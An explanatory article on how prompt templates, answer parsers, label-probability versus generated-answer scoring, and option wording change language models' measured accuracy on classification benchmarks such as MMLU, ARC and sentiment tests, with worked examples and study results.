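# How prompt templates and answer parsing change the measured accuracy of language models in classification tests

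## How does a model's text become an accuracy score?

A classification test checks how well a system assigns items to a fixed set of categories. The system might label film reviews as positive or negative, mark emails as spam or not spam, or choose one of four answers to each exam question. Researchers and companies use such tests to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual result is accuracy, the percentage of items for which the model's answer matches the correct one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the method in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. People label the correct answer for each item in a test set, and the evaluator then runs the system on every item and counts the matches.

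A language model takes in text and puts out text, but accuracy is calculated from categories. The tester therefore has to turn each item into text the model can respond to, then turn the response into one of the categories. Different choices in either step can give the same model different scores.

### One review, step by step

Take the sentence "I love this movie." A test set stores it together with its correct category, positive.

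The evaluator usually inserts the item to be classified into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap for the item, such as "Is this review positive or negative? Review: [item] Answer:". Filling the gap turns the template into a prompt. The words "positive" and "negative" are the option labels, the names that stand for the categories in the prompt. "A" and "B" or "1" and "0" would work too. Templates often have more parts. Those in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) contain a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of everything else), the instruction with the question and its options, and sometimes a format constraint, such as a request to reply in the form "Answer: A". Evaluators may also put a few solved examples before the item.

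The model may write only "Positive", or it may write "The reviewer clearly enjoyed the film, so the sentiment is positive" or "This is a glowing review". A human reader would recognize all three as positive, but the evaluator needs a parser, a rule-based procedure that assigns a category to each response or marks it as having no usable answer. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes the simplest such rule, which associates each class with a word or phrase, searches the output for it, and returns the class whose phrase appears. If the phrase for the positive class is "positive", this rule classifies the first two responses correctly but finds no match in the third.

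The evaluator then compares the parser's category with the correct one, scores each item 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, and divides the total by the number of items to get the accuracy.

The choice of parser can change the accuracy score considerably. Suppose a test has 1,000 reviews and the model's responses express the right category for 900 of them, but 50 of those 900 use words like "glowing" that are not in the parser's word list. If the evaluator counts an empty result as an error, accuracy is 85%. If the evaluator adds the missing words to the list, the same 1,000 responses score 90%.

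A model's accuracy score also depends on how its results are averaged. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used test, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Its official script averages over all questions. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain one of the main software packages for running such tests, report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that averaging the 57 subject scores instead changes the result by several percentage points.

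### The procedure as a formula

Written compactly, the whole procedure is

$$\text{Acc}(f, p, s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\, s(f(p(x_i))) = y_i \,\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is its correct category and $N$ is the number of items. Inside the brackets, the template $p$ first turns the item into a prompt, the model $f$ then turns the prompt into a response, and the parser $s$ turns the response into a category. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false.

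Molfese and colleagues write accuracy as Acc(f, s), a function of the model and the extraction method, and treat the prompt as a separate experimental setting. The version above adds the template as a third argument because it can also change the result for the same model and test items.

The symbol $f$ also covers the settings used to generate a response, including its maximum length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce "positive" on one run and "negative" on the next. Molfese and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model always continues with the most probable word, and cut responses off at 512 tokens.

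### Reading probabilities or reading text

There are two main ways to get an answer from a language model, and the difference between them depends on how the model produces text. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write a response, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities, and repeats until a special token marks the end.

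In label-probability scoring, the model generates no text. The evaluator takes as the answer whichever option label the model gives the highest probability immediately after the prompt. In generated-answer scoring, the evaluator lets the model finish its response and then parses the text for an answer.

For the film review, label-probability scoring compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after "Answer:". If they are 0.30 and 0.02, the answer is positive. It is also positive if they are 0.003 and 0.002, although the model would almost certainly have written something else if asked to generate text. Here $f$ returns probabilities instead of text, and $s$ picks the label with the highest one. Coverage, the share of responses to which the parser assigns a category, is therefore always 100%.

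Complications begin when a label is longer than one token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which evaluators compute as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Each additional token lowers the sum, so this rule favours short answers. Suppose a model gives "very" a probability of 0.5, then "positive" a probability of 0.5, and gives the single token "negative" 0.3. The rule selects "negative", because "very positive" has a probability of 0.25. If the evaluator divides each answer's sum by its number of tokens, "very positive" scores higher instead. Biderman and colleagues list this correction and two others. One divides the sum by the answer's length in bytes, and the other subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question, because some phrases are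 likely in any context. Each correction is a different version of $s$, so the choice between them can change the answer even when the model's probabilities stay the same.

Which method is better depends partly on the model and on whether its probabilities are available. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) argues against label probabilities because they do not test what the model writes. Biderman and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots, whose users read generated text and never see a probability. But they also defend label probabilities, the older method, for small models and for base models, which have not had the extra training that teaches models to follow instructions. A base model may give the right option the highest probability and still be unable to write a readable answer. Many companies that offer their models over the internet do not disclose the probabilities, so outside evaluators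 can use only the generated text.

### From filled blanks to whole sentences

Parsing was a much smaller problem when prompting was new. Around 2020 and 2021, researchers who classified text with prompts typically gave the model a blank to fill. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of that work, divides the method into three steps called prompt addition, answer search and answer mapping.

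Their running example is the review used above. Prompt addition turns it into "I love this movie. Overall, it was a [Z] movie", where [Z] marks the blank. For the answer search, the researcher fixes a list of permitted words, here "excellent", "good", "OK", "bad" and "horrible". The model computes how probable the text is with each word in the blank, and the search selects the word with the highest score. Answer mapping then converts that word into a category, from very positive to very negative. This step is necessary because the words are not themselves the categories, and several words can stand for one category. For example, "excellent", "fabulous" and "wonderful" could all mean very positive.

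The table that links words to categories soon became known as the verbalizer. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2021) give an example of a sentiment classifier in *OpenPrompt*, a software toolkit for this kind of prompting. Its template appends "It is" and a blank to the text, and its verbalizer pairs positive with "great" and negative with "terrible". In another example, "bad" stands for negative, while "good", "wonderful" and "great" all stand for positive. A person can choose the words, or an algorithm can search for them.

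Answer mapping was trivial in this setup because a model could return a word such as "glowing" only if the researcher had put it on the list of possible answers beforehand.

Chat models are base models that developers have trained further on large collections of instructions with suitable responses, a process called instruction tuning. One sample in Jurafsky and Martin asks for the sentiment of "The show was a big disappointment" and gives "Negative" as the response. A model trained this way can answer a question in ordinary language, without a blank to fill or a list of words to choose from, but its answer is no longer guaranteed to be a single word. Evaluators also began to ask for reasoning before the answer, because this chain-of-thought prompting often makes the answer more accurate. Molfese and colleagues point out that label-probability scoring does not work with such prompts, because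 it reads the probabilities before the model has written any reasoning. A parser does the same job as answer mapping in the survey by Liu and colleagues, except that its input can be any text.

Recent papers use different rules to extract answers from a model's text. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural norms, has a task with two categories, universal and specific. Its parser looks for a field that begins with "Label:" and reads the word after it. If the field is missing, it searches the whole response for a keyword. A second pass applies looser patterns that can handle bold type or reasoning around the answer. Responses it still cannot read stay in the data as "unknown". *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looks for phrases such as "The answer is (A)" and falls back on a lone letter in the final sentence. A response that fits neither rule counts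 as incorrect and lowers the model's score, whereas *ScopeBench* sets such responses aside as unknown.

*QVAC Genesis III* uses a second language model, called a model-based extractor, to extract the answer from the response. The extractor is instructed to find the option that the response settled on, without solving the question or judging whether the answer is right. It can also report that the response contains no answer, or several. The evaluation then compares the extracted option with the correct one. Other evaluators write an answer dictionary by hand, listing the words and phrases that count for each category.

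### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are also classification tests, but unlike the categories in a sentiment test, their answer letters change meaning from question to question. For example, option B is a muscle in one question and a line of computer output in another. Molfese and colleagues therefore define each item as a question, its own set of choices, and the correct choice.

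To read some answers correctly, a parser needs the question's options as well as the model's response. Jurafsky and Martin give a sample question about what the Python expression "a" + "ab" produces, with the options (A) Error, (B) aab, (C) ab and (D) a ab. A model that replies "aab" is right, but a parser that looks for a standalone option letter will find none. If the model replies "a ab", a parser that ignores capitalization could mistake the lone "a" for option A. The number of options can also vary. Nearly every question in ARC, a school science test, has four, but Biderman and colleagues note one with five.

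*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes three formats that evaluators use to present these questions under label-probability scoring.

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question only | The full text of each option |
| Multiple-choice | The question and the lettered options | The letters |
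| Hybrid | The question and the options without letters | The full text of each option |

The choice of format can decide whether a model looks competent. On the harder part of ARC, Biderman and colleagues measured 50.1% for Mistral-7B with the cloze format and 72.4% with letters. Falcon-7B instead fell from 40.2% with the cloze format to 25.9% with letters, which is about what blind guessing achieves with four options. On the easier part of the test, an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, fell even further, from 72.4% with the cloze format to 26.5% with letters. The researchers read its responses to the lettered prompts and found that it was failing to follow the format, so the 26.5% understated its knowledge of school science.

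Qian and colleagues found that such choices can also largely reverse a ranking. They compared six small Norwegian models, which differed only in their training data, under two setups that both relied on label probabilities. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.6, where −1 is an exact reversal, and the model that came first in one came last in the other. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the format, because the setups also differed in how they corrected for answer length and combined the tasks, and one measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Still, a developer who used only one setup to choose training data would not have known that the other favored different data.

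### What a published score leaves out

A published score usually names the model and the dataset, as in "72.4% on ARC". This specifies $f$ and the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ in the formula, but not $p$ or $s$. Biderman and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to work out how the developers of the Llama and Mistral models had tested them on ARC. Only lettered prompts gave scores consistent with the published ones, so they inferred that the developers had used letters, though they knew of no technical report that said so.

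Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different procedures. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face, which runs a public ranking of models, tested one set of models with three existing implementations of MMLU. Biderman and colleagues report that the scores differed widely, as did the order of the models. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM objects that developers had reported MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, which makes the scores hard to compare. It uses standardized prompts for its own results and publishes every raw prompt and prediction. When such records include the full responses, other researchers can rescore them with a different parser without rerunning the model, but changing the template still requires a new run.

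## How much does the wording of the prompt change the score?

Changing the prompt template can move accuracy by anywhere from a fraction of a point to tens of points, even with the same model and test items. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, meaning variation in a model's measured results across prompts that ask for the same thing. Many template edits also change the task, which should change the model's answers, so the resulting variation is not prompt sensitivity under this definition.

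### Four kinds of change

An evaluator can change a template's layout, reword its instruction, add solved examples, or ask a different question. The table shows each change applied to the film review template "Is this review positive or negative? Review: [item] Answer:".

| Change | Example | Is it still the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | "Answer:" becomes "ANSWER:", or a space becomes a line break | Yes |
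| Paraphrase | The question becomes "Would you call this review positive or negative?" | Usually |
| Added examples | Two reviews with their correct categories come before the item | Yes, but the model has more information |
| Different question | The question becomes "Does the reviewer recommend this film?" | No |

One way to check whether an edit preserves a prompt's meaning is to consider whether a careful person would give every item the same label under both versions. Layout changes almost always pass this check. A paraphrase can fail it because of a single word. The word "tone" in "Is the tone of this review positive or negative?" changes the question, since a cheerful review can still pan the film. Solved examples don't change the question, but they show the model what form the answer should take and where one category ends and the next begins. Renaming or reordering the options has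 separate effects.

### Layout

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied the formatting of prompts that contained a few solved examples, without changing their meaning. The accuracy of one open model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a 76-point gap means the worse format in that comparison scored at most 24%. Random guessing would average at least 25% on a test with four or fewer equally common categories. A gap that wide suggests a problem beyond uncertainty about the answer. The model may have repeatedly picked the same wrong label or stopped giving permitted answers.

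The sensitivity remained in larger models, with more solved examples and after instruction tuning. Sclar and colleagues also found that the formats that suited one model often did not suit another, and that format performance correlated only weakly between models. Evaluators usually give every model the same template to make a comparison fair, but the choice of template can then determine which model leads. Suppose model A scores 80% with a colon after "Answer" and 70% without it, while model B scores 72% and 78%. A leads by eight points with the colon, and B leads by eight without it. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) likewise concluded in *Mind Your Format* that good formats do not transfer between models, so an evaluator cannot find the best format on one model and reuse it for the rest.

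Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, testing 50 open models on ARC and MMLU with five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. They measured how much each template changed the way a model combines the words of a question, but did not compare accuracy.

Their unit of measurement is the interaction, the effect that a group of words has together beyond the effects of its parts. Their example is "green hand", which means "beginner" only when both words are present. To calculate an interaction, the researchers mask words and record $v$, the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. For two words $a$ and $b$, it is

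$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where the brackets list the words left visible. The researchers then calculate the same interaction under two templates and take the relative difference:

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

This value is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign or vanishes. A model's score is the average of this value over its important interactions, all pairs of templates and all items.

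The scores ran from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so even the most stable model showed large internal changes. Many of these changes did not affect the output. In the cases the researchers plotted, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even though the model gave the same answer. The score is therefore a poor guide to how many points of accuracy a model loses because of a template, although models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers.

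Within model families, Qin and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive, as were almost all instruction-tuned ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, were more sensitive than models that use the whole network for every token. The researchers suggest that a small change in the prompt may send the text through different parts of the network. Larger size and instruction tuning may therefore reduce sensitivity, but they do not remove it, as the earlier finding showed.

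### Paraphrases

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, replaced the usual single instruction for each task with a diverse set of paraphrases. The models' scores and ranking differed notably from those in single-prompt tests. The paper recommends that developers measure a model's robustness by averaging its scores over many prompts, and that people choosing a model for a product compare the score each model gets with its own best prompt.

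An unchanged average can still hide many changed answers. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, made small edits to the prompts for 11 classification tasks. Even minor ones changed a considerable share of the answers, yet most left accuracy about where it was. The arithmetic explains how both can be true. If $g$ of the $N$ items go from wrong to right and $l$ go from right to wrong, then

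$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{g - l}{N}, \qquad \text{share of items affected} = \frac{g + l}{N}$$

If rewording the prompt in a 1,000-item test makes 80 wrong answers right and 75 right answers wrong, accuracy rises by half a percentage point, although 155 items have changed. In a test with three or more categories, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which neither figure counts. The half point matters to someone comparing average scores, but the 155 items matter more to someone who acts on each answer, for example by deleting comments that a model marks as toxic.

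Some of their edits did lower accuracy. One was specifying an output format, which evaluators often do to make responses easier to parse. Jailbreaks, text added to a prompt to make a chatbot ignore its restrictions, lowered accuracy more. Two of them made ChatGPT refuse about 90% of the time. Two others caused refusals in fewer than 3% of cases but still lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

The effect of one edit can also vary widely between tasks. Gan and Mori (2023), in *Sensitivity and Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Template in Japanese*, tested six models on 1,000 items from each of three Japanese datasets, with no solved examples in the prompt. MARC-ja has two sentiment categories, JNLI has three categories for the relation between two sentences, and JSTS has six similarity scores from 0 to 5. The researchers wrote a base question and four variants of it. One added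 an instruction in front, one dropped the polite ending "desu", one replaced the question mark with a full stop, and one used a different sentence pattern. For sentiment, the new pattern changed "Which is it, positive or negative?" to "Is it positive, or is it negative?"

With GPT-4, swapping the question mark for a full stop changed accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and dropping "desu" changed it by 2.1 to 2.5. The new sentence pattern added 1.4 points on sentiment and nearly 24 on JNLI. Three models show how much the ranking on JNLI depended on the template:

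| Template (JNLI accuracy, %) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | LLaMA-7B-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction | 40.4 | 31.6 | 15.1 |
| Base question | 25.5 | 49.7 | 15.7 |
| No "desu" | 27.6 | 43.1 | 18.3 |
| Full stop | 25.4 | 48.7 | 17.1 |
| New sentence pattern | 49.2 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Average | 33.6 | 44.2 | 24.1 |

LLaMA-7B-LoRA, a small open model with extra training on Chinese and Japanese text, ranks first of the three models with one template and last with all the others. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend reporting both a model's average score across templates and its best score. GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest average, but LLaMA-7B-LoRA has the highest score with any single template.

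Not every variant preserved the task, so these figures need some care. In JSTS, the base question describes each of the six scores in words, while the version with the new sentence pattern describes only 0 and 5. GPT-4 fell from 48.4% to 37.1% with that version, but it also had less information about what the scores meant. The JNLI templates have a different flaw, which is that they use "synonymous" for the dataset's entailment category, in which the first sentence implies the second. "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is playing an instrument", but the two are not synonymous, so a model could answer the question correctly as written and still be marked wrong.

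The scoring may account for part of the swing too. Gan and Mori cut responses off after 10 tokens, searched them for a label word, and counted any response without one as wrong. GPT-4's 25% on JNLI is below the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common categories, so some templates may have led to answers in which the parser found no label. The researchers report accuracy but not coverage, the share of responses that contained a label word, so wrong labels are hard to separate from missing ones. The 2025 paper *Flaw or Artifact?*, named for this wider dispute, reconsiders how evaluators measure prompt sensitivity.

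*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) provides only weak evidence that rewording affects accuracy on medical questions. The study reworded 100 medical exam questions and gave them to five models, including GPT-3.5, Llama3 and BioBERT. It reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% with the original wording to 94–95% after changes to sentence structure. Those numbers closely resemble the study's response rates (the share of responses that count as valid), and its main results table has no separate row for correct answers. Some of the rewording also changed the meaning of the questions. For example, the study replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument for doing it).

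### Added examples and roles

Solved examples add information, so a change in accuracy after adding them is not a sign of instability. They can also make a model less sensitive to the rest of the template. Qin and colleagues found that adding even one example substantially reduced their measure of sensitivity in every model they tested, and that further examples usually helped less. They suggest that one example is enough to show the model what the task is, so it then relies less on the layout.

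Many users also start their prompts by giving the model a role. Amin and Schuller (2024), in *On Prompt Sensitivity of ChatGPT in Affective Computing*, compared 15 prompts on GPT-3.5, using 1,000 items each for sentiment, toxicity and sarcasm. They set the temperature to zero, so random word choice explains little of the difference between prompts. The base prompt asked only for one of two labels, and most of the others added text to it.

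| Text added to the base prompt | Sentiment | Toxicity | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 87.9 | 62.2 |
| "World-class expert" at the task | 77.2 | 87.6 | 72.1 |
| The same, with detailed format rules | 78.4 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Expert at Python programming | 75.6 | 70.5 | 59.5 |
| Confused person who is "barely guessing" | 71.3 | 67.2 | 58.3 |
| Request to work step by step | 80.2 | 80.7 | 64.9 |

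Calling the model an expert raised accuracy on sarcasm by 10 points but barely changed it on the other tasks. When the researchers added format rules to the same prompt, nearly all of the gain disappeared. Someone who tried only one of these prompts could easily misjudge whether the expert role helps.

A small part of the gain may come from excluding responses the parser couldn't read. It could read 95.8% of the sarcasm responses with the expert role and 100% with the base prompt, and the accuracy figures appear to cover only readable responses. If the unreadable ones count as errors, the expert prompt scores about 69%, still well above 62%.

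Of the two roles that lowered accuracy on toxicity the most, the Python expert is much better evidence of prompt sensitivity. Expertise in Python has nothing to do with whether a comment is toxic, so a human annotator would ignore that sentence, yet accuracy fell 17 points. GPT-3.5's 21-point drop when told to act confused and barely guess could reflect obedience to the prompt, since a person given the same instruction might reasonably give worse answers too.

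These tests all used either open models or 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. None of these is among the leading commercial models of late 2026, so the effects may differ in size in those newer models. The trend Qin and colleagues found across model sizes gives some reason to expect smaller effects in stronger models, but they measured internal changes in open models, not the accuracy of the newest systems.

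### Changing the question

Replacing a few words in a yes-or-no question produced one of the largest recent effects. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct on multi-label classification, where a document can belong to several categories at once. LLaDA-8B-Instruct is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks in a text instead of always predicting the next token.

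For every document and category, the prompt contained the document, a question such as "Does this document express trade?", and a blank for the answer. The evaluator compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the blank, using a cut-off tuned on 200 labelled examples to decide how probable "yes" had to be relative to "no". This is a form of label-probability scoring, which doesn't parse free text, so parsing errors cannot explain the results.

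Accuracy is not very informative here, because most categories do not apply to most documents and a model could score well by always answering "no". Kumar used F1, which ignores correct "no" answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of categories the model assigns correctly, $FP$ the number it assigns wrongly, and $FN$ the number it misses. Micro-F1 is calculated from the totals of these counts over all categories, so categories with many assignments affect it most. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare and common categories have equal weight.

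The table shows two of the datasets. Reuters contains news articles on 20 topics, and ECtHR contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with 10 articles of the human rights convention as categories.

| Dataset | Wording of the relation | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | "express" | 60.6 | 67.2 |
| Reuters | "main topic of article is" | 80.5 | 68.8 |
| Reuters | "article is about" | 75.6 | 68.3 |
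| Reuters | "article concerns" | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| ECtHR | "express" | 48.8 | 43.3 |
| ECtHR | "case concerns" | 47.1 | 41.9 |
| ECtHR | "case is about" | 47.5 | 45.8 |
| ECtHR | "violation of" | 40.6 | 35.3 |

On Reuters, "main topic of article is" scored 20 points higher in micro-F1 than "express". When Kumar repeated both conditions with three different draws of the 200 tuning examples, the average gain was smaller, with micro-F1 rising from 62.8 to 78.1. Average macro-F1 barely changed, from 66.1 to 66.0. The wording therefore did not make the model better at the typical topic. The gain must come from a few topics that contribute many correct assignments or false alarms to the pooled count used for micro-F1.

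Most of this difference seems to come from asking a better question. An article about a grain harvest may "express" trade without having trade as its topic, so a careful person would answer differently depending on which of the two the prompt asked about. Kumar's breakdown by topic supports this, since the model assigned "trade" far more often than the people who labelled the articles did. The three wordings that refer to the article's topic all beat "express" by at least 12 points. The 2.8-point gap between "is about" and "concerns", which mean nearly the same thing, more plausibly reflects prompt sensitivity, but a gap that small could also come from the choice of tuning examples.

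Wording that seems more suitable does not always raise the score. On ECtHR, the two neutral rewordings changed micro-F1 by less than two points, while "violation of" lowered it by eight. On EURLEX57K, a set of EU laws, "main legal topic is" scored lower (9.3) than "express" (11.9). No wording could have raised micro-F1 on that dataset above about 47, because the evaluator asked about only 32 of the 100 categories for each law, and those 32 included just 31% of the correct ones.

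The wording of the prompt also affects comparisons between models. On Reuters, LLaDA scored 60.6 with its default wording, while BART-MNLI, an older classifier that also uses templates, scored 68.2. After Kumar used the tuning examples to select a template for each model, their scores were nearly equal, at 78.1 and 77.0. The same procedure lowered BART-MNLI's micro-F1 from 33.3 to 15.7 on Jigsaw, a set of online comments with six kinds of toxicity. Jigsaw comments average 0.2 labels each, so 200 comments contain only about 40 labels, and a template can score well on so few by luck.

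### Why would equivalent prompts give different results?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of a particular next token $y$, such as the letter of the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the model near $h_0$ by a straight line, so that the change in output is a slope multiplied by a distance:

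$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ contains the slope in every direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two such lists is never larger than the product of their lengths. Within the approximation, this gives an upper limit on the difference between the prompts:

$$\big|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big| \le \big\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

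If either the slope or the distance between the two prompts were close to zero, the prompts would have to give almost the same probability. The researchers measured both factors in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama3.2-3B on ARC, the slope shrank in later layers, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the product of the two also rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison brought images of the same category closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models, unlike such a classifier, spread equivalent prompts apart.

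A high upper limit allows for a large difference but does not show that one exists. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only over short distances, and a distance of 70 may be too long. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. They found that the limit rose with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure that averages how often a model is right with one template and wrong with another. However, they checked this within each family of models, and each family had only two or three members.

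In a more direct test, the researchers ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC, the average difference in log-probability between prompts was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

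This is good evidence that the differences in output pass through the hidden states. That is expected, since later layers have little else to use, and copying one prompt's hidden state into the calculation for another prompt makes the rest of the two calculations more alike. The experiment does not explain why training produces models that represent equivalent prompts so differently.

The account is also about probabilities, which can change without changing the answer. Suppose a model gives the options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 with one template. With another template, the model is more likely to begin with a word such as "The", and all four probabilities fall to a tenth of those values. The log-probability of A drops by 2.3, close to the average difference in Qwen1.5-4B, but label-probability scoring still selects A.

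Three of the study's 12 templates instruct the model to reply with A, B, C or D. Some templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. All 12 present the same question, but they differ in how clearly they indicate that the next token should be a single letter. Part of the measured difference may therefore reflect the form of the expected answer and have little to do with which option the model would choose.

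## What changes when the answer options are renamed or reordered?

Renaming the answer options can change accuracy by a single point or by more than forty. When a prompt lists its options, each label is both part of the input, where it describes the category, and the output that the model has to write or whose probability the evaluator reads. Changing "offensive" to "hateful" therefore changes both the question and the answer. How often a model picks a label depends on what the word means, how common it was in the training text and where it appears in the prompt.

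### Choosing a word for each category

In the older fill-in-the-blank method, the prompt does not list the options, so the label is only an output. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) used verbalizers that map each category to a single hand-picked word. For restaurant reviews rated one to five stars, they chose "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great".

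If $M(w \mid P(x))$ is the raw score the model gives to word $w$ in the blank of prompt $P(x)$, and $v(l)$ is the word for category $l$, the probability of that category is

$$q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{M(v(l) \mid P(x))}}{\sum_{l'} e^{M(v(l') \mid P(x))}}$$

The sum includes only the chosen words, so replacing "okay" with "average" can change the probabilities of all five ratings, even though the prompt and the model's scores for every word stay the same.

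Schick and Schütze had too few labelled examples to tell in advance which words would work best as names for the answer options. For MNLI, a dataset in which one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, they used two verbalizers, or sets of answer words: "Right", "Wrong" and "Maybe", and "Yes", "No" and "Maybe". They trained a model for every pairing of template and verbalizer and combined the results.

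Trying every combination of label words to find the one that makes the labelled examples most probable is impractical, because 10 categories and 10,000 candidate words give $10^{40}$ combinations. Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*, instead searched for one category's words at a time. Their first scoring rule returned words such as "the" and "Your" for nearly every category. Any single word has a probability close to zero in most blanks, so the rule barely penalized words that also fit the wrong categories. A second rule, based on the ratio between a word's probability and the probability of all other words, found "Linux", "hardware" and "software" for questions about computers. It did worse on MNLI, where its words for implication included "Yes" and "Sure" but also "Register", "Computer" and "Alan".

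The researchers then compared sources of words on four datasets, training a model on 50 labelled examples each time (accuracy in %):

| Source of the words | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.3 | 83.4 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 57.2 |
| Older search method | 55.2 | 85.0 | 58.2 | 52.6 | 62.8 |
| New search method | 55.9 | 84.2 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Picked by hand | 60.0 | 86.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |

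Hand-picked words performed best on every dataset. A person knows what the category means, while a search over 50 examples can't easily distinguish relevant words from words that happen to fit those examples. Random words did surprisingly well on AG's News, a set of news articles on four topics, probably because the model learned during training what they stood for.

The gap between hand-picked and automatically chosen label words narrows with more training examples. Thaminkaew, Lertvittayakumjorn and Vateekul (2023), in *Label-Aware Automatic Verbalizer for Few-Shot Text Classification*, tested verbalizers, the words that stand for each category, in five languages. On AG's News with four training examples per category, hand-picked words reached a macro-F1 of 79.1, compared with 68.1 for words found by Schick and colleagues' search. With 32 examples per category, the scores were 86.7 and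 85.4. The method from *Automatic Multi-Label Prompting* (2022), which selects several words per category, scored 71.6 with four examples. Its words for business news included "to", "50" and "2020".

Thaminkaew and colleagues did best on AG's News (81.1 with four examples) by starting the search from hand-picked words. They had the model fill in the blank after phrases like "It was business and", which produced words such as "money" and "profit". On Indonesian sentiment, hand-picked words alone scored 49.1 with four examples, against 53.8 to 61.1 for the three search methods, although scores varied so much between training runs that the smaller of these gaps may be chance. The researchers could not test hand-picked words in Tagalog because the model's vocabulary had no single token for "napakasama" ("very bad").

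### Replacing a category name with a synonym

With a chat model, the evaluator usually names the categories in the prompt. In *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023) replaced the category names in six social media datasets with alternatives from a thesaurus. They tested GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-OA, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on a hate speech dataset whose two categories are offensive and non-offensive.

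| Category name in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-OA |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (original) | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Toxic | 64.1 | 70.7 |
| Abusive | 72.2 | 64.8 |
| Hateful | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Derogatory | 68.2 | 58.1 |

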